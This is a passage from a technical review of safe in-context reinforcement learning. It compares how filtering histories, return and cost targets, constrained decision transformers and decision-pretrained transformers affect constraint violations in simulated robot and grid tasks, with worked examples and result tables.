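In HalfCheetah, replacing all the weak histories with strong ones almost tripled the return, but the violation rate also rose from 17.3 to 29.8 per cent. The violation rate first fell to 10.5 per cent when three quarters of the histories were strong, then nearly tripled when the last quarter was replaced. Mean cost followed the same pattern, falling from 4.90 to 2.23 and then rising to 8.41. In all five environments, the violation rate was higher with 100 per cent strong histories than with 75 per cent, though the difference was small in PointGoal.

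The safety of the demonstrations did not carry over to the model. In HalfCheetah, the teacher with the strong expert exceeded its budget in 12.3 per cent of its training episodes, while the model trained on that teacher alone did so in 29.8 per cent of its test episodes. With the weak expert, the teacher exceeded the budget more often than the model, in 25.6 per cent of episodes compared with 17.3 per cent. In Ant, with the strong expert, the rates were 7.3 per cent for the teacher and 48.0 per cent for the model.

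Kwon and colleagues don't isolate the cause. The strong expert may be harder to imitate safely, because a model that copied its deliberate speeding but misjudged the remaining budget would exceed it. The weak histories also include more runs with no cost, in which the teacher never reached the speed limit. These make up 27 per cent of the weak runs in HalfCheetah and 46 per cent in Ant, compared with at most 13 per cent of the strong ones. Such runs could teach the model some restraint, but their share falls gradually as strong histories replace weak ones, so they don't easily explain a sudden jump between 75 and 100 per cent strong histories. With only three training runs per setting, some of the jump may be chance.

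PointGoal is another complication, because the return there was highest with no strong histories at all. In the two navigation tasks, the weak expert's episodes lasted about 56 steps and the strong expert's about 23. The training loss is computed per step, so when 75 per cent of the histories are strong, they supply only about 55 per cent of the training steps. Discarding weak histories also removes long stretches of driving around, some of which may be useful practice at searching.

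The composition of the data mattered more for safety than the amount. The main models in the study had the same half-and-half mixture but twice as many histories per task. Their violation rates were almost the same in DarkRoom and PointGoal and between 1 and 4 percentage points higher in the other environments. So a filter that removes half the data doesn't necessarily make a model less safe, if enough remains for it to learn the task.

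These rates are averages over a whole deployment, which lasted ten episodes in HalfCheetah. First episodes could account for almost all of the lowest rate there, 10.5 per cent, but not the highest, 29.8 per cent, which means at least 22 per cent of the later episodes also exceeded the budget. The choice of histories therefore changed how the model behaved after the first episode. The published averages don't show whether any mixture made the first episode itself safer.

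## Does asking for high return or low cost remove it?

Instead of permanently deleting histories with a filter, engineers can keep them all and let the user select among the recorded behaviours at deployment. They label each recorded step with the reward or cost that followed it and train the model to predict actions from both the labels and the context. The user then enters the outcome they want in place of the label. This target changes how a model behaves, but it has the least effect in the first episode, when the model has no information about the new task and a good outcome in the records may have come from luck.

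### How a target selects actions

Let $h$ be the history so far, including the current state. Let $P(\text{target}\mid h,a)$ be the probability that the target outcome follows if the source takes action $a$ and then carries on as usual. By Bayes' rule, a model that fits the labelled records perfectly chooses its actions with probability

$$\pi(a\mid h,\text{target}) = \frac{\pi(a\mid h)\,P(\text{target}\mid h,a)}{\sum_b \pi(b\mid h)\,P(\text{target}\mid h,b)} .$$

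Dai, Tomasi and Ghiassian (2024) derive this formula for return targets in *In-context Exploration-Exploitation for Reinforcement Learning*. The first factor is how likely the source was to take each action. The second raises the probability of actions that were often followed by the target outcome, whether or not the source had any control over that outcome.

A high return target favours behaviour from late in training. Suppose again that a tenth of the training stretches come from the early part of a run, where one episode in ten earns the reward, and that nine in ten later episodes earn it. With an empty context and a target of 1, the probability that the model should imitate an early stage falls from 10 per cent to

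$$\frac{0.1\times 0.1}{0.1\times 0.1+0.9\times 0.9}\approx 1.2\text{ per cent}.$$

In Safe AD, Moeini and colleagues use return labels to distinguish the early, intermediate and expert phases of their thinned-out histories. But asking for a high return has the same drawback as cutting off the start of the histories, because in a new room the model copies the source's late behaviour without the information the source had gathered.

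A high target can also favour actions that reach it only by luck. Suppose a safe action always returns 5, while a gamble returns 10 one time in ten and otherwise returns 0 and damages the robot. The source gambles 1 per cent of the time. Only the gamble can return 10, so a model with a target of 10 gambles every time. Its average return is 1, compared with 4.96 for the source, and the chance of damage rises from 0.9 to 90 per cent. A target of 5 would make it choose the safe action every time, but the user would have to know that 5 is the highest return the agent can reliably get.

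### Return targets and chance

Return targets in transformers go back to the Decision Transformer (2021), which takes the states, actions and return-to-go of a single episode as input. In training, the return-to-go at each step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode. At deployment, it starts at the user's target and falls by each reward the agent receives.

Whether the agent can meet a target depends on how much of the outcome it controls. Selecting records by their outcome changes the mix of both the source's actions and the environment's responses, but the agent can reproduce only the actions. In a deterministic task that the model has fully identified, the same actions lead to the same result, so a perfect model would meet any target found in the matching records. In the gamble, the target also selects the one outcome in ten that paid, which the agent cannot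 cause.

In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) study return and cost targets and warn that data from highly random tasks may include episodes that had high return and low cost only because of lucky starting conditions.

A dark room is deterministic, since its goal and obstacles never move. But a new agent doesn't know which room it is in, so the result of stepping onto a new square is effectively random to it. Each episode adds context that reduces this uncertainty, so return and cost targets should become more reliable.

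### Asking to beat the previous episodes

Dai and colleagues adapted return targets to in-context learning. Their method, in-context exploration-exploitation (ICEE), trains a transformer on sequences of several episodes from the same task. The episodes don't have to come from a learner.

ICEE also removes the source's action probabilities from the formula above. It weights each recorded action by $\mathcal{U}(a)/\pi_k(a\mid o)$, where $\mathcal{U}$ gives every action the same probability and $\pi_k(a\mid o)$ is the source's probability of taking action $a$ after observation $o$. With five possible actions, an action the source takes half the time gets a weight of 0.4, and one it takes 5 per cent of the time gets a weight of 4.

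This correction helps when the source has bad habits, but it can also remove good ones. Suppose the source takes a hazardous shortcut only 5 per cent of the time, and the shortcut and the safe route earn the same return. With the correction, a model given only a return target takes the shortcut half the time. The source's preference for the safe route appeared in the data only as a difference in how often it took each route, and the weights cancel that difference.

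One of ICEE's two return targets is a label for the whole episode, equal to 1 if the episode earned more than every episode before it. At deployment the label is always 1, which prompts the agent to beat its best earlier episode. The first episode has no earlier one to beat, so the label can't help select a better start.

The other target is the return still to come in the episode. ICEE draws it at random instead of always asking for the maximum, using

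$$q(c)\propto p(c)\left(\frac{c-c_{\min}}{c_{\max}-c_{\min}}\right)^{\kappa},$$

where $p(c)$ is a second model's prediction of the return and $\kappa$ sets how strongly to favour high values. In the example of the gamble, $\kappa=1$ would produce a target of 10 only 0.2 per cent of the time, while $\kappa=10$ would produce it 51 per cent of the time. A modest $\kappa$ therefore protects against rare lucky outcomes, but a large one brings the gamble back.

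Dai and colleagues tested ICEE in dark rooms and in the Key-to-Door task, with 100 new games for each environment. The training data came from a policy that knew where the goal was but strayed from the direct route at random, with a different amount of noise in each episode. ICEE learned to solve new games within tens of episodes. AD, trained on the same data, performed slightly worse than the policy that generated the data. A Decision Transformer trained on one episode per game failed in most games.

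When Dai and colleagues sorted the episodes from noisiest to least noisy, AD did improve over the run and solved the games by the end. No learner had produced these records, so AD had copied improvement that came only from the sorting. This is further evidence that AD can replay a schedule.

In another test, the training policy stepped left two thirds of the time, while the test goals were always on the right. ICEE clearly outperformed a version that didn't correct for the training policy's bias, and AD with sorted episodes failed. In the other rooms, the correction made little difference. None of the rooms had obstacles, so the results show that return targets can speed up a search, but they don't show whether the targets make it safer.

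### Asking for zero cost

A zero-cost target can select luck in the same way. Suppose the source explores 80 per cent of the time and waits otherwise. Exploring is harmless nine times in ten, and waiting is always harmless. With a target of zero cost, the probability of exploring becomes

$$\frac{0.8\times 0.9}{0.8\times 0.9+0.2\times 1}\approx 0.78 .$$

Asking for a harmless outcome lowers exploration only from 80 to about 78 per cent, and the chance of harm from 8 to 7.8 per cent, because most of the exploration in the records was harmless.

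The target has more effect on behaviour that needs luck many times in a row. In the earlier dark-room example, half the runs are slow and enter two new squares in their first episodes, and half are fast and enter ten. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be on any of the 80 squares around the start. If the model picks one of these paces and keeps to it, Bayes' rule gives roughly the following results in a new room.

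| Target for the first episode | Chance of the fast pace | Average new squares | Expected new obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6.0 | 1.9 |
| Return of 1 | 83% | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| Cost of 0 | 5% | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Both | 20% | 3.6 | 1.1 |

The two targets work against each other. An agent that enters more squares is more likely to find the goal but also more likely to hit an obstacle, so a high return target makes the first episode more dangerous. A cost target of zero slows the agent down as much as a filter that keeps only the runs without an early collision. But unlike the filter, it leaves the other runs in the training data, where the model can learn how the source reacted to a collision. With a cost target of zero, the agent still hits 0.7 new obstacles on average.

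Asking for low cost makes some hazards easier to avoid. If every room has a pit in the same corner, every record of a fall has a cost of at least 1, so a perfect model with a target cost of zero would never step into the pit, even in its first episode. Plain AD would fall in as often as its source. But in the task with a hazard on the left or right, both directions appear equally often in the harmless records, so the model's first guess is still wrong half the time.

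### Adding a cost target to the Decision Transformer

Liu and colleagues found that adding a cost target to a Decision Transformer wasn't enough to make it safe. They tested it on simulated robots that earned reward for running or driving in circles and incurred cost for leaving a safe area or, in the running tasks, for going too fast. The model earned high returns, but its average cost exceeded the limit in all five tasks.

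One difficulty is that a user can ask for an impossible combination. Suppose the target is a return of 100 at a cost of 5, but the best record with a cost of at most 5 earned only 70. The model has no example of what to do, and it might sacrifice either target. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), which Liu and colleagues developed, resolves the conflict by adding artificial examples. It takes the best record within the requested cost,

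$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau} R(\tau)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\tau)\le\kappa,$$

where $R(\tau)$ and $C(\tau)$ are the record's total reward and cost and $\kappa$ is now the cost target. It then adds a copy of this record to the data, relabelled with the impossible combination. In the example, the record that earned 70 also appears with the labels 100 and 5, so the model learns to stay within the cost target when it can't meet both.

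CDT also predicts a distribution over actions instead of a single action, and an entropy term in the loss penalizes distributions that are too narrow. The table compares its results with those of simpler versions, averaged over the five tasks. A return of 100 matches the best record in the data, and a cost above 1 exceeds the limit.

| Model | Return | Cost | Tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
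| CDT | 83.0 | 0.72 | 0 of 5 |
| CDT without relabelled records | 85.0 | 1.54 | 5 of 5 |
| CDT without the entropy term | 82.5 | 0.74 | 1 of 5 |
| CDT predicting a single action | 86.0 | 4.55 | 4 of 5 |
| Decision Transformer with a cost target | 86.4 | 4.42 | 5 of 5 |
| Imitation of safe records only | 71.0 | 0.39 | 0 of 5 |

CDT earned higher returns than a model that imitated only the safe records, and its average cost stayed within the limit in every task. Its actual cost rose and fell with the cost target. When Liu and colleagues kept the cost target fixed and raised the return target, CDT's cost stayed within the limit, while the version without relabelled records eventually exceeded it.

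These are good results, but Liu and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same task, so the results don't show that a model can avoid hazards it hasn't met. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also cautions that the actual returns of such models don't necessarily match their targets.

Relabelling would be less useful in a family of rooms with hidden goals. In the best first episode that meets a low cost target, the agent happened to walk straight to the goal along a clear path. The same path may cross obstacles in the next room. Liu and colleagues limit the influence of lucky episodes by removing rare outliers and using several records close to the best one. But when hazards are hidden, lucky first episodes are a normal part of the data, so removing outliers may not be enough.

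### Two meanings of cost-to-go

Moeini and colleagues built Safe AD, which takes both kinds of target, on the CDT architecture. Its training loss at each step is

$$-\log \pi_\theta\left(a_t \,\middle|\, s_t,\, h_{t-1},\, \hat r_t,\, \hat c_t\right),$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is the context, and $\hat r_t$ and $\hat c_t$ are the total reward and cost that actually followed in the rest of the episode. The losses they give include neither the relabelled records nor the entropy term. For continuous actions, the model learns to predict a single average action, much like the version of CDT that exceeded its limit in four of the five tasks.

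In the study of cautious teachers by Kwon and colleagues, cost-to-go instead means the budget the teacher had left. Suppose a teacher starts an episode with a budget of 10 and hits two obstacles. Moeini and colleagues would label the start of the episode 2, and the label would fall to 1 and then 0 with each hit, while Kwon and colleagues would start at 10 and fall to 9 and then 8.

A user who enters 10 is asking the first system for an episode like those that cost 10, but allowing the second to incur a cost of up to 10. The second system's cost target also doesn't select for lucky episodes, because the experimenters set the budget before the teacher acted. The model learns what the teacher did with that much budget left, whether or not the episode went well. The return target can still select for lucky episodes in both systems, because the return-to-go is the reward that actually followed.

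Moeini and colleagues tested how Safe AD responded to 100 pairs of targets. They raised the return target together with the cost target, using

$$\text{return target} = \max\left(0.1,\ \frac{\text{cost target}}{\text{largest cost target}}\right).$$

The largest cost target was 10 in the grid, 50 in the navigation tasks and 5 in the velocity tasks. Safe AD responded inconsistently as the return and cost targets rose. If it had treated the cost target as an allowance, it should have acted more boldly and earned more. In the grid, its total return was relatively high when the cost target was low and tended to fall as the target rose. SCARED, the group's method for optimising return and cost directly, earned more in every environment as its budget rose.

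Return may decline in the grid as the cost-to-go target rises because the target also selects a stage of the source's training. The source, PPO-Lagrangian, incurred most of its cost early in training, when it seldom found the goal. A high target therefore leads the model to imitate early, unskilled episodes and earn less return than it would with a low target, which selects later, more skilled ones. If this explanation is right, the model followed the target correctly, but a user who set a high target would not have meant to ask for unskilled behaviour.

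Moeini and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and their paired targets allow others. An episode in their grid ends when the agent earns its single reward of 1, so every recorded return-to-go is either 0 or 1, and a target such as 0.4 matches no record. The two targets also rose together, so we can't tell from the results which one caused the decline.

### Training with one budget or many

Kwon and colleagues tested whether a model handles its budget better after training on many different budgets. They collected one set of histories in which the teacher always started with the largest budget, and another in which the starting budgets were drawn evenly from the whole range. They trained Safe AD on each set with the same settings.

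With a fixed budget, the teacher has little budget left only after it has incurred a lot of cost, so the model never learns how the teacher would begin an episode with a small budget. To measure this gap, Kwon and colleagues plotted the training steps on a 400-cell grid of return-to-go against remaining budget and counted the cells reached. They also measured how evenly the steps were spread, from 0 if all were in one cell to 1 if they were spread evenly over all 400.

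The table gives these figures for both sets of histories. The last three columns show how Safe AD's results changed when it trained on varied budgets instead of a fixed one.

| Environment | Cells reached, fixed and varied | Evenness, fixed and varied | Change in final return | Change in mean cost | Change in cost in each training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 179, 400 | 0.549, 0.935 | +0.167 | −0.81 | −0.78, −0.91, −0.74 |
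| PointGoal | 40, 40 | 0.346, 0.551 | Nearly doubled | +0.84 | +0.53, +0.77, +1.23 |
| CarGoal | 40, 40 | 0.371, 0.560 | +0.247 | +1.54 | +1.51, +0.80, +2.31 |
| HalfCheetah | 315, 400 | 0.707, 0.894 | +36.7 | −0.81 | −0.39, −0.58, −1.47 |
| Ant | 279, 400 | 0.696, 0.906 | +38.4 | +1.00 | +1.29, −1.95, +3.67 |

In the navigation tasks, the return-to-go is always 0 or 1, so the steps can reach at most 40 cells.

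Varied budgets spread the training steps more evenly in all five environments. Safe AD's average return rose in all of them, but its cost fell only in DarkRoom and HalfCheetah. Kwon and colleagues also tested A-Lag, a version of Safe AD that penalises actions with a high predicted cost during deployment. With varied budgets, its cost fell everywhere except PointGoal, but its return fell in Ant. DarkRoom and HalfCheetah were the only environments where both methods had higher return and lower cost.

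The DarkRoom result is the most encouraging for the early episodes, because the advantage in return and cost appeared early in the deployment and lasted to the end. Safe AD's violation rate fell by 8.5 percentage points, from about 31 to 23 per cent. In Ant, the change in violation rate ranged from a drop of 13.5 points in one training run to a rise of 30 points in another, so the average is of little use for predicting the result of a new training run.

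The experiment doesn't show that variety itself caused the improvement. At test, Kwon and colleagues drew budgets from the whole range, so a model trained only on the largest budget often started with a value it had never seen at the start of an episode. They acknowledge that this mismatch is part of the measured effect. Training a model on a single small budget, or on a few budgets spread across the range, would have helped separate the effect of variety from that of the mismatch.

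### Why a target is not a constraint

Kwon and colleagues also trained a version of CDT on the varied-budget histories and tested it on new tasks. The table compares it with Safe AD and lists CDT's result first in each column. The average overrun is the average amount by which over-budget episodes exceeded their budgets.

| Environment | Final return | Mean cost | Violation rate | Average overrun |
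|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 0.010, 0.894 | 2.14, 3.85 | 10.8%, 22.9% | 4, 3 |
| PointGoal | 0.326, 0.173 | 16.98, 10.04 | 19.5%, 13.9% | 44, 30 |
| CarGoal | 0.468, 0.489 | 20.97, 14.77 | 27.0%, 20.7% | 35, 28 |
| HalfCheetah | 284.9, 206.7 | 22.06, 3.70 | 23.9%, 12.3% | 85, 20 |
| Ant | 387.0, 350.9 | 43.24, 5.55 | 36.4%, 35.6% | 111, 6 |

In DarkRoom, CDT had the lower violation rate, but it almost never found the goal. In the velocity tasks, it got a higher return than Safe AD at a far higher cost. The cost budgets in those tasks were at most 15, and when CDT exceeded its budget in Ant, it did so by about 111 on average.

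The comparison is not a fair test of the original CDT, because Kwon and colleagues gave the targets once, at the start of the context, while the original updates them at every step. They also used Safe AD's training settings without tuning them for CDT. Still, the result shows a model can receive a budget as input and exceed it many times over.

The training loss doesn't penalise the model for later exceeding its cost target, because it measures only how well the model predicts the recorded actions. When engineers label each record with its actual return and cost, the training data also contain no examples of a missed target. A constraint, by contrast, limits the expected cost of the agent's own behaviour. In the example of exploring and waiting, a constraint of zero expected cost would rule out exploring, while a target of zero cost leaves it at 78 per cent.

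A target also gives the model little help once something has gone wrong. Suppose the label is the cost that followed and the user asks for zero. After one collision, subtracting the cost gives a target of −1. No record has a negative cost, so the model never learned how to respond to that target. Kwon and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the remaining budget from going below zero, but the model then imitates a teacher that has run out of budget. In DarkRoom, that teacher still tries a new move about every 2.7 steps while it searches, so a perfect copy could keep hitting new obstacles with no budget left.

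The return target may add to the risk at the start. Kwon and colleagues chose it from a range based on the teacher's best episodes in training, and they reset it to the same value at the start of every test episode. In its first episode, the model was therefore conditioned on a return that the teacher had probably reached only after finding the goal or the speed limit. A lower return target for the first episode might slow the search and reduce its cost. They drew the return target and the budget independently but report averages over both, so their results don't show whether a lower target would have made the start safer.

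## What do decision-pretrained transformers do differently?

A decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) reads a record of interactions with a task and learns to predict the optimal action for that task, though the actions in the record may be poor. Filters and targets, by contrast, can only select among the actions the source took. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the design. A DPT never imitates the source's mistakes, but at the start of a new task it can only guess which action is optimal, and a wrong guess can be dangerous.

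### Training on the optimal action

To build one training example, the experimenters draw a task, collect a context of interactions with it, pick a query state and look up the optimal action $a^\star$ in that state. The model then minimises

$$-\sum_{j}\log \pi_\theta\!\left(a^\star \mid s_{\text{query}},\, D_j\right),$$

where $D_j$ is the first $j$ transitions of the context. Suppose a random agent wandered around a dark room and happened to touch the goal in the top row. If the query state is a square in the bottom row, the target is "up", whatever the random agent did there. With the same record, AD would learn to predict the random agent's own moves.

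For their ten-by-ten dark room, Lee and colleagues collected 1,000 contexts of 100 random steps for each of the 100 possible goals, then trained on 80 goals and held out 20. They labelled the data with a simple rule that moves up or down to the goal's row, then left or right to the goal. The transformer gets no information about the order of the transitions, because order rarely matters for working out the task. It therefore has little chance to reproduce a learner's gradual improvement, as AD can.

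At deployment, a DPT agent starts with an empty context and samples each action from the model's probabilities. It adds each episode to the context only after the episode ends, whereas AD's context grows with every step. A collision early in DPT's first episode therefore can't affect the rest of that episode.

### Acting on a guess

The loss is smallest when the model gives each action the probability that it is optimal, considering all the tasks that fit the context:

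$$\pi(a\mid s,D)=\sum_{g}P(g\mid D)\,\pi^\star_g(a\mid s).$$

Here $P(g\mid D)$ is the probability of task $g$ given the context $D$, and $\pi^\star_g$ is the optimal policy for that task. Posterior sampling, an established exploration method, arrives at the same probabilities by drawing one task from $P(g\mid D)$ and acting optimally for that task for a whole episode. It then updates $P(g\mid D)$ with what happened and draws again.

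Lee and colleagues prove that a modified DPT produces every sequence of states and actions with the same probability as posterior sampling. The modified model also receives the states it has visited and the actions it has chosen so far in the episode, which keep it acting on one guess about the task. The original model in effect makes a new guess at every step, and Lee and colleagues describe it as a convenient approximation. The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution perfectly, that the training data cover every situation it can encounter, and that whoever collected the contexts chose actions based only on what they had observed.

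Under the last assumption, the source's action probabilities are the same for every task that fits the record, so they cancel out of $P(g\mid D)$. Two sources that can produce the same records therefore lead to the same model, even if one is careful and the other reckless. Lin and colleagues likewise find that the algorithm DPT imitates does not depend on the one that gathered the data. DPT therefore can't inherit the source's early behaviour, whether reckless or cautious, so using a safer source would not make DPT's own early behaviour safer.

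The difference between the original and modified versions matters for safety. Suppose an agent with a perfect model, trained on labels that ignore obstacles, uses posterior sampling in the nine-by-nine dark room with 25 evenly scattered obstacles. It picks a possible goal square, walks to it and, if the goal isn't there, stands still for the rest of the episode. The average goal is 4.5 squares from the centre, and each new square has a 0.31 chance of holding an obstacle, so the agent hits about 1.4 obstacles, compared with four to five for the random agent. It hits fewer because it enters fewer squares, which also makes it less likely to find the goal in that episode.

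The original DPT would do no better than the random agent. When it is one row above the centre, five of the nine rows lie below it, so a fresh guess sends it straight back with probability 5/9. It stays near the middle of the room for almost all of its twenty moves and hits about five obstacles, some of them repeatedly. Adding each transition to the context as it happens would let the model react sooner, and its training covers contexts of every length. But if the labels ignore obstacles, training would still not teach the model to avoid one it has hit.

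### A guarantee about reward

The link to posterior sampling gives DPT a bound on its regret, the total return it loses compared with an agent that always acts optimally. For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected regret over $K$ episodes is at most

$$\tilde{O}\!\left(C\,H^{3/2}\,S\sqrt{AK}\right),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps per episode, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. $C$ limits how much more common any task can be at deployment than in training, and $\tilde{O}$ leaves out constants and logarithms. Since the bound grows with $\sqrt{K}$, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

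The bound is too loose to limit the loss in the first episode. In the nine-by-nine room with 20 moves per episode and $C=1$, it is $16{,}200\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes, even with the constants and logarithms left out. No agent can lose more than $20K$, so the bound is uninformative below about 656,000 episodes.

Even a tight bound on regret would not limit unsafe behaviour. Suppose four corridors lead to the same reward and one of them contains a hazard that doesn't affect the reward. An agent that picks a corridor at random has zero regret but hits the hazard on a quarter of its trips, however long it operates.

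### Results against AD

The first experiments used five-armed slot machines with noisy payouts. Lee and colleagues trained DPT on 100,000 contexts from randomly generated policies, and it explored about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling, which is posterior sampling for this kind of problem. In another experiment, ten arms shared a hidden linear structure, and the contexts came from a version of Thompson sampling that did not use this structure. DPT lost much less reward than this source and came close to LinUCB, which is given the structure in advance. A model trained to imitate the source would not be expected to improve on it this way.

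In the ten-by-ten dark room, the agent has 100 steps and earns 1 for each one it spends on the goal. When the context was a random agent's record with an average return of 1.1, DPT earned 61.5 on goals it had not seen in training. AD did well with expert contexts but worse with random ones. Starting from an empty context, DPT found the goals faster than AD on average and reached a higher final return than RL², which trains a network directly on reward. DPT also learned faster than both in Miniworld, where the agent sees images of a room with four coloured boxes.

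The AD baseline may have been weak because its context covered only 100 steps, or one episode. Laskin and colleagues found that AD needed a context of two to four episodes to learn near-optimally. DPT's context was equally short, but DPT only has to find evidence of the goal, whereas AD also has to detect improvement between episodes.

In a fairer comparison, Lee and colleagues trained both methods on data from the same PPO runs, which lasted 1,000 episodes on each of the 80 training goals. DPT's contexts came from those runs, and the trained PPO policies supplied its labels. This version of DPT performed about as well as the one with exact labels and still better than AD, so its advantage over AD came from what it learned to predict.

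None of these tasks had hazards, and the results are reported as returns and regret. Faster learning probably means fewer aimless episodes, but the experiments don't test whether the remaining ones are safe.

### Four corridors, one hazard

A robot crosses a building once per episode. One of four corridors, chosen at random, contains a hidden hazard. Suppose, in DPT's favour, that the optimal labels always avoid the hazard and are picked at random from the three safe corridors.

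On the first trip, posterior sampling guesses where the hazard is and takes one of the other three corridors. It hits the real hazard if the guess is wrong, which has a probability of 3/4, and it then happens to pick the hazardous corridor, which has a probability of 1/3:

$$\tfrac34\times\tfrac13=\tfrac14 .$$

No method can do better on this trip, because nothing distinguishes the corridors. Now suppose the robot gets through corridor 2 unharmed. The hazard must be in one of the other three, so a new guess is wrong with probability 2/3, and the chance of a hit is

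$$\tfrac23\times\tfrac13=\tfrac29 .$$

The robot now knows that corridor 2 is safe and could avoid all further risk by using it again. Posterior sampling does so only a third of the time, because it chooses equally among the three corridors that are safe under its guess, even though two of them are untested. If the robot keeps choosing this way, it eventually enters the hazardous corridor unless it tries all three safe ones first, so the chance that it ever hits the hazard is 3/4.

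Small changes to the labels or to the choice of action make a large difference:

| Rule | Hit on first trip | Hit on second trip after a clean first | Ever hits the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from reward alone, hazard doesn't affect reward | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Hazard-avoiding labels, ties broken at random | 25% | 22% | 75% |
| Hazard-avoiding labels, always the lowest-numbered safe corridor | 25% | 6% | 31% |
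| Most probable action instead of a sampled one, ties broken at random in the labels | 25% | 0% | 25% |

With the third rule, the label is corridor 1 unless the hazard is there. Once the robot has passed through corridor 1 safely, every remaining guess leads it back there. Labelling consistently is an easy precaution when several actions are equally good, but nobody appears to have tested it for this purpose.

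The last rule works because corridor 2 is safe under every remaining guess and so has the highest probability, 1/3 compared with 2/9 for each of the others. Lee and colleagues have DPT choose the most probable action when it works from a fixed dataset and sample actions when it has to explore. Sampling makes the agent try options it is unsure about, which helps it learn but also exposes it to hazards.

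Always taking the most probable action can be unsafe, because the labels record how often an action is best but not how much harm it does when it isn't. Suppose a known safe corridor earns 0.8. An untested shortcut earns 1 in the 60 per cent of buildings where it is clear, but contains a serious hazard in the rest. The shortcut is the optimal label in 60 per cent of the training tasks, so the robot always takes it and hits the hazard 40 per cent of the time. Sampling actions from the predicted probabilities lowers this to 24 per cent.

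### Labels that respect a cost limit

Engineers could include safety in DPT's training by taking the labels from a policy that maximizes reward within a cost budget. The contexts would also have to record costs. The original ones contain only states, actions and rewards, so a hazard that doesn't affect reward wouldn't show up in them.

Such labels would help most with hazards common to all tasks, such as a pit in the same corner of every room. No label would lead into the pit, so a well-trained DPT would avoid it from its first move. The model would also learn from the labels to avoid any other hazard as soon as it appears in the context.

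DPT's labels would not teach the model to search carefully, because the policy that supplies them knows the whole task and never has to act under uncertainty. Suppose the robot could give up 0.1 of its reward for a scan that reveals the hazardous corridor. A policy that already knows where the hazard is would never use the scan, so the scan never appears as a label and a perfect DPT never uses it. Similarly, DPT learns to wait, or to prefer a tested route to an untested one, only if an informed agent would do the same.

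An agent can also exceed the budget by following a plan that would have met it in a different room. With a budget of 2, an informed policy might cross two obstacles on purpose to save time. An agent that copies this plan for a guessed room hits whatever obstacles lie along that route in the real room. If the route enters eight new squares of the dark room, the agent hits 2.5 obstacles on average, which is over the budget.

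Better labels would come from a policy that starts with the same information as the model and plans its search to limit harm, but finding such a policy is most of the original problem. Kwon and colleagues' hand-written teacher is one attempt at it. They compare their approach to training on expert data as in DPT, but their teacher's histories include the search, which DPT's labels leave out.

No published evaluation of DPT appears to have measured cost during adaptation. Moeini and colleagues state that existing in-context methods have no mechanism for handling costs. They compared their own method with Safe AD and with two methods that update their weights on each new task. Neither they nor Kwon and colleagues included DPT in their comparisons. It is therefore unknown how often DPT would exceed a cost budget, or whether constrained labels would help in practice.

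### Doing without optimal labels

DPT needs the optimal action for many states in every training task. A two-line rule provides this action in a dark room, but for a robot arm someone first has to solve each task, which is why Chen and colleagues tested DPT only in dark rooms. The results with PPO labels show that good approximate labels can be enough, but producing them still requires a trained policy for every task.

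Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) propose a method that needs no separate labels in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*. Their Decision Importance Transformer (DIT) goes back to predicting the recorded actions but gives more weight to the good ones. The weight of an action is

$$w=\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\eta}\right),$$

where the advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much more return the source earns after taking $a$ than it earns from that state on average. The parameter $\eta$ controls how far the model may move away from the source.

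Suppose the source steps left 70 per cent of the time, earning nothing, and right 30 per cent of the time, earning 1. The advantages are −0.3 and 0.7. With $\eta=1$, the value in the experiments, the perfect model steps left 46 per cent of the time, and with $\eta=0.25$, 4 per cent of the time. So DIT makes the source's bad actions less frequent but doesn't remove them. If stepping left also damages the robot, the weight doesn't change, because the advantage counts only reward.

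The advantages aren't known in advance, and each task may have only a few recorded episodes. Dong and colleagues therefore train two more transformers to estimate the advantages from the returns in each record, using patterns across all tasks. They also prove that the ideal weighted policy earns more than the source on average when the advantages are small, which is again a guarantee about reward.

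DIT did almost as well as DPT on slot machines. In the dark room it started with lower returns than both DPT and AD, but overtook them within 40 episodes. It also beat AD on robot-arm and running tasks, though DPT did clearly better than DIT with the robot arm. The dark room has no hazards, so low early returns there aren't evidence of danger, but they do suggest that weighting the source's actions does little to improve the first episodes. The data were less poor than the title suggests. In the dark room, the experimenters mixed optimal moves with random ones and kept the average reward below 30 per cent of the optimum. They acknowledge that the method needs sources with reasonable rewards and is unlikely to work with purely random data.

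*Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons* (Chen and Paternain, 2024) introduces State-Action Distillation (SAD), which generates action labels from random data. From a chosen state, SAD tries each action once, follows each with a fixed number of random steps, and labels the state with the action that led to the highest return. If no action reaches the goal in time, it picks another state. This works when the best first step for a random agent is also the best for an expert, as in a grid with a single goal, where moving closer to the goal helps both.

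SAD beat DIT, the strongest other method trained on random data, by an average of 135.2 per cent across two slot-machine problems, two dark rooms and Miniworld when each model started from an empty context. Most of that average comes from the slot machines, where DIT lost roughly four times as much reward as SAD. In the other three tasks, SAD's return was 22 to 42 per cent higher than DIT's. On average, SAD came within 12.3 per cent of a DPT trained on optimal labels, but in Miniworld it reached only about half of that DPT's performance.

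Hazards could break the assumption behind SAD. Suppose a narrow ledge leads to a goal worth 1 and a wide path leads to one worth 0.5. An expert always crosses the ledge safely. A random agent falls off nine times in ten, so its average return there is 0.1. It reaches the end of the wide path three times in ten, for an average of 0.15. SAD would then tend to label the wide path as the best choice, so its labels near hazards could be safer actions that earn less reward than an expert could get. Chen and Paternain show that the assumption can fail with two goals, depending on the goals' rewards and on how heavily the agent discounts later rewards. Their navigation experiments have only one rewarded goal and no hazards.

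## Can optimising outcomes or checking actions correct what imitation leaves?

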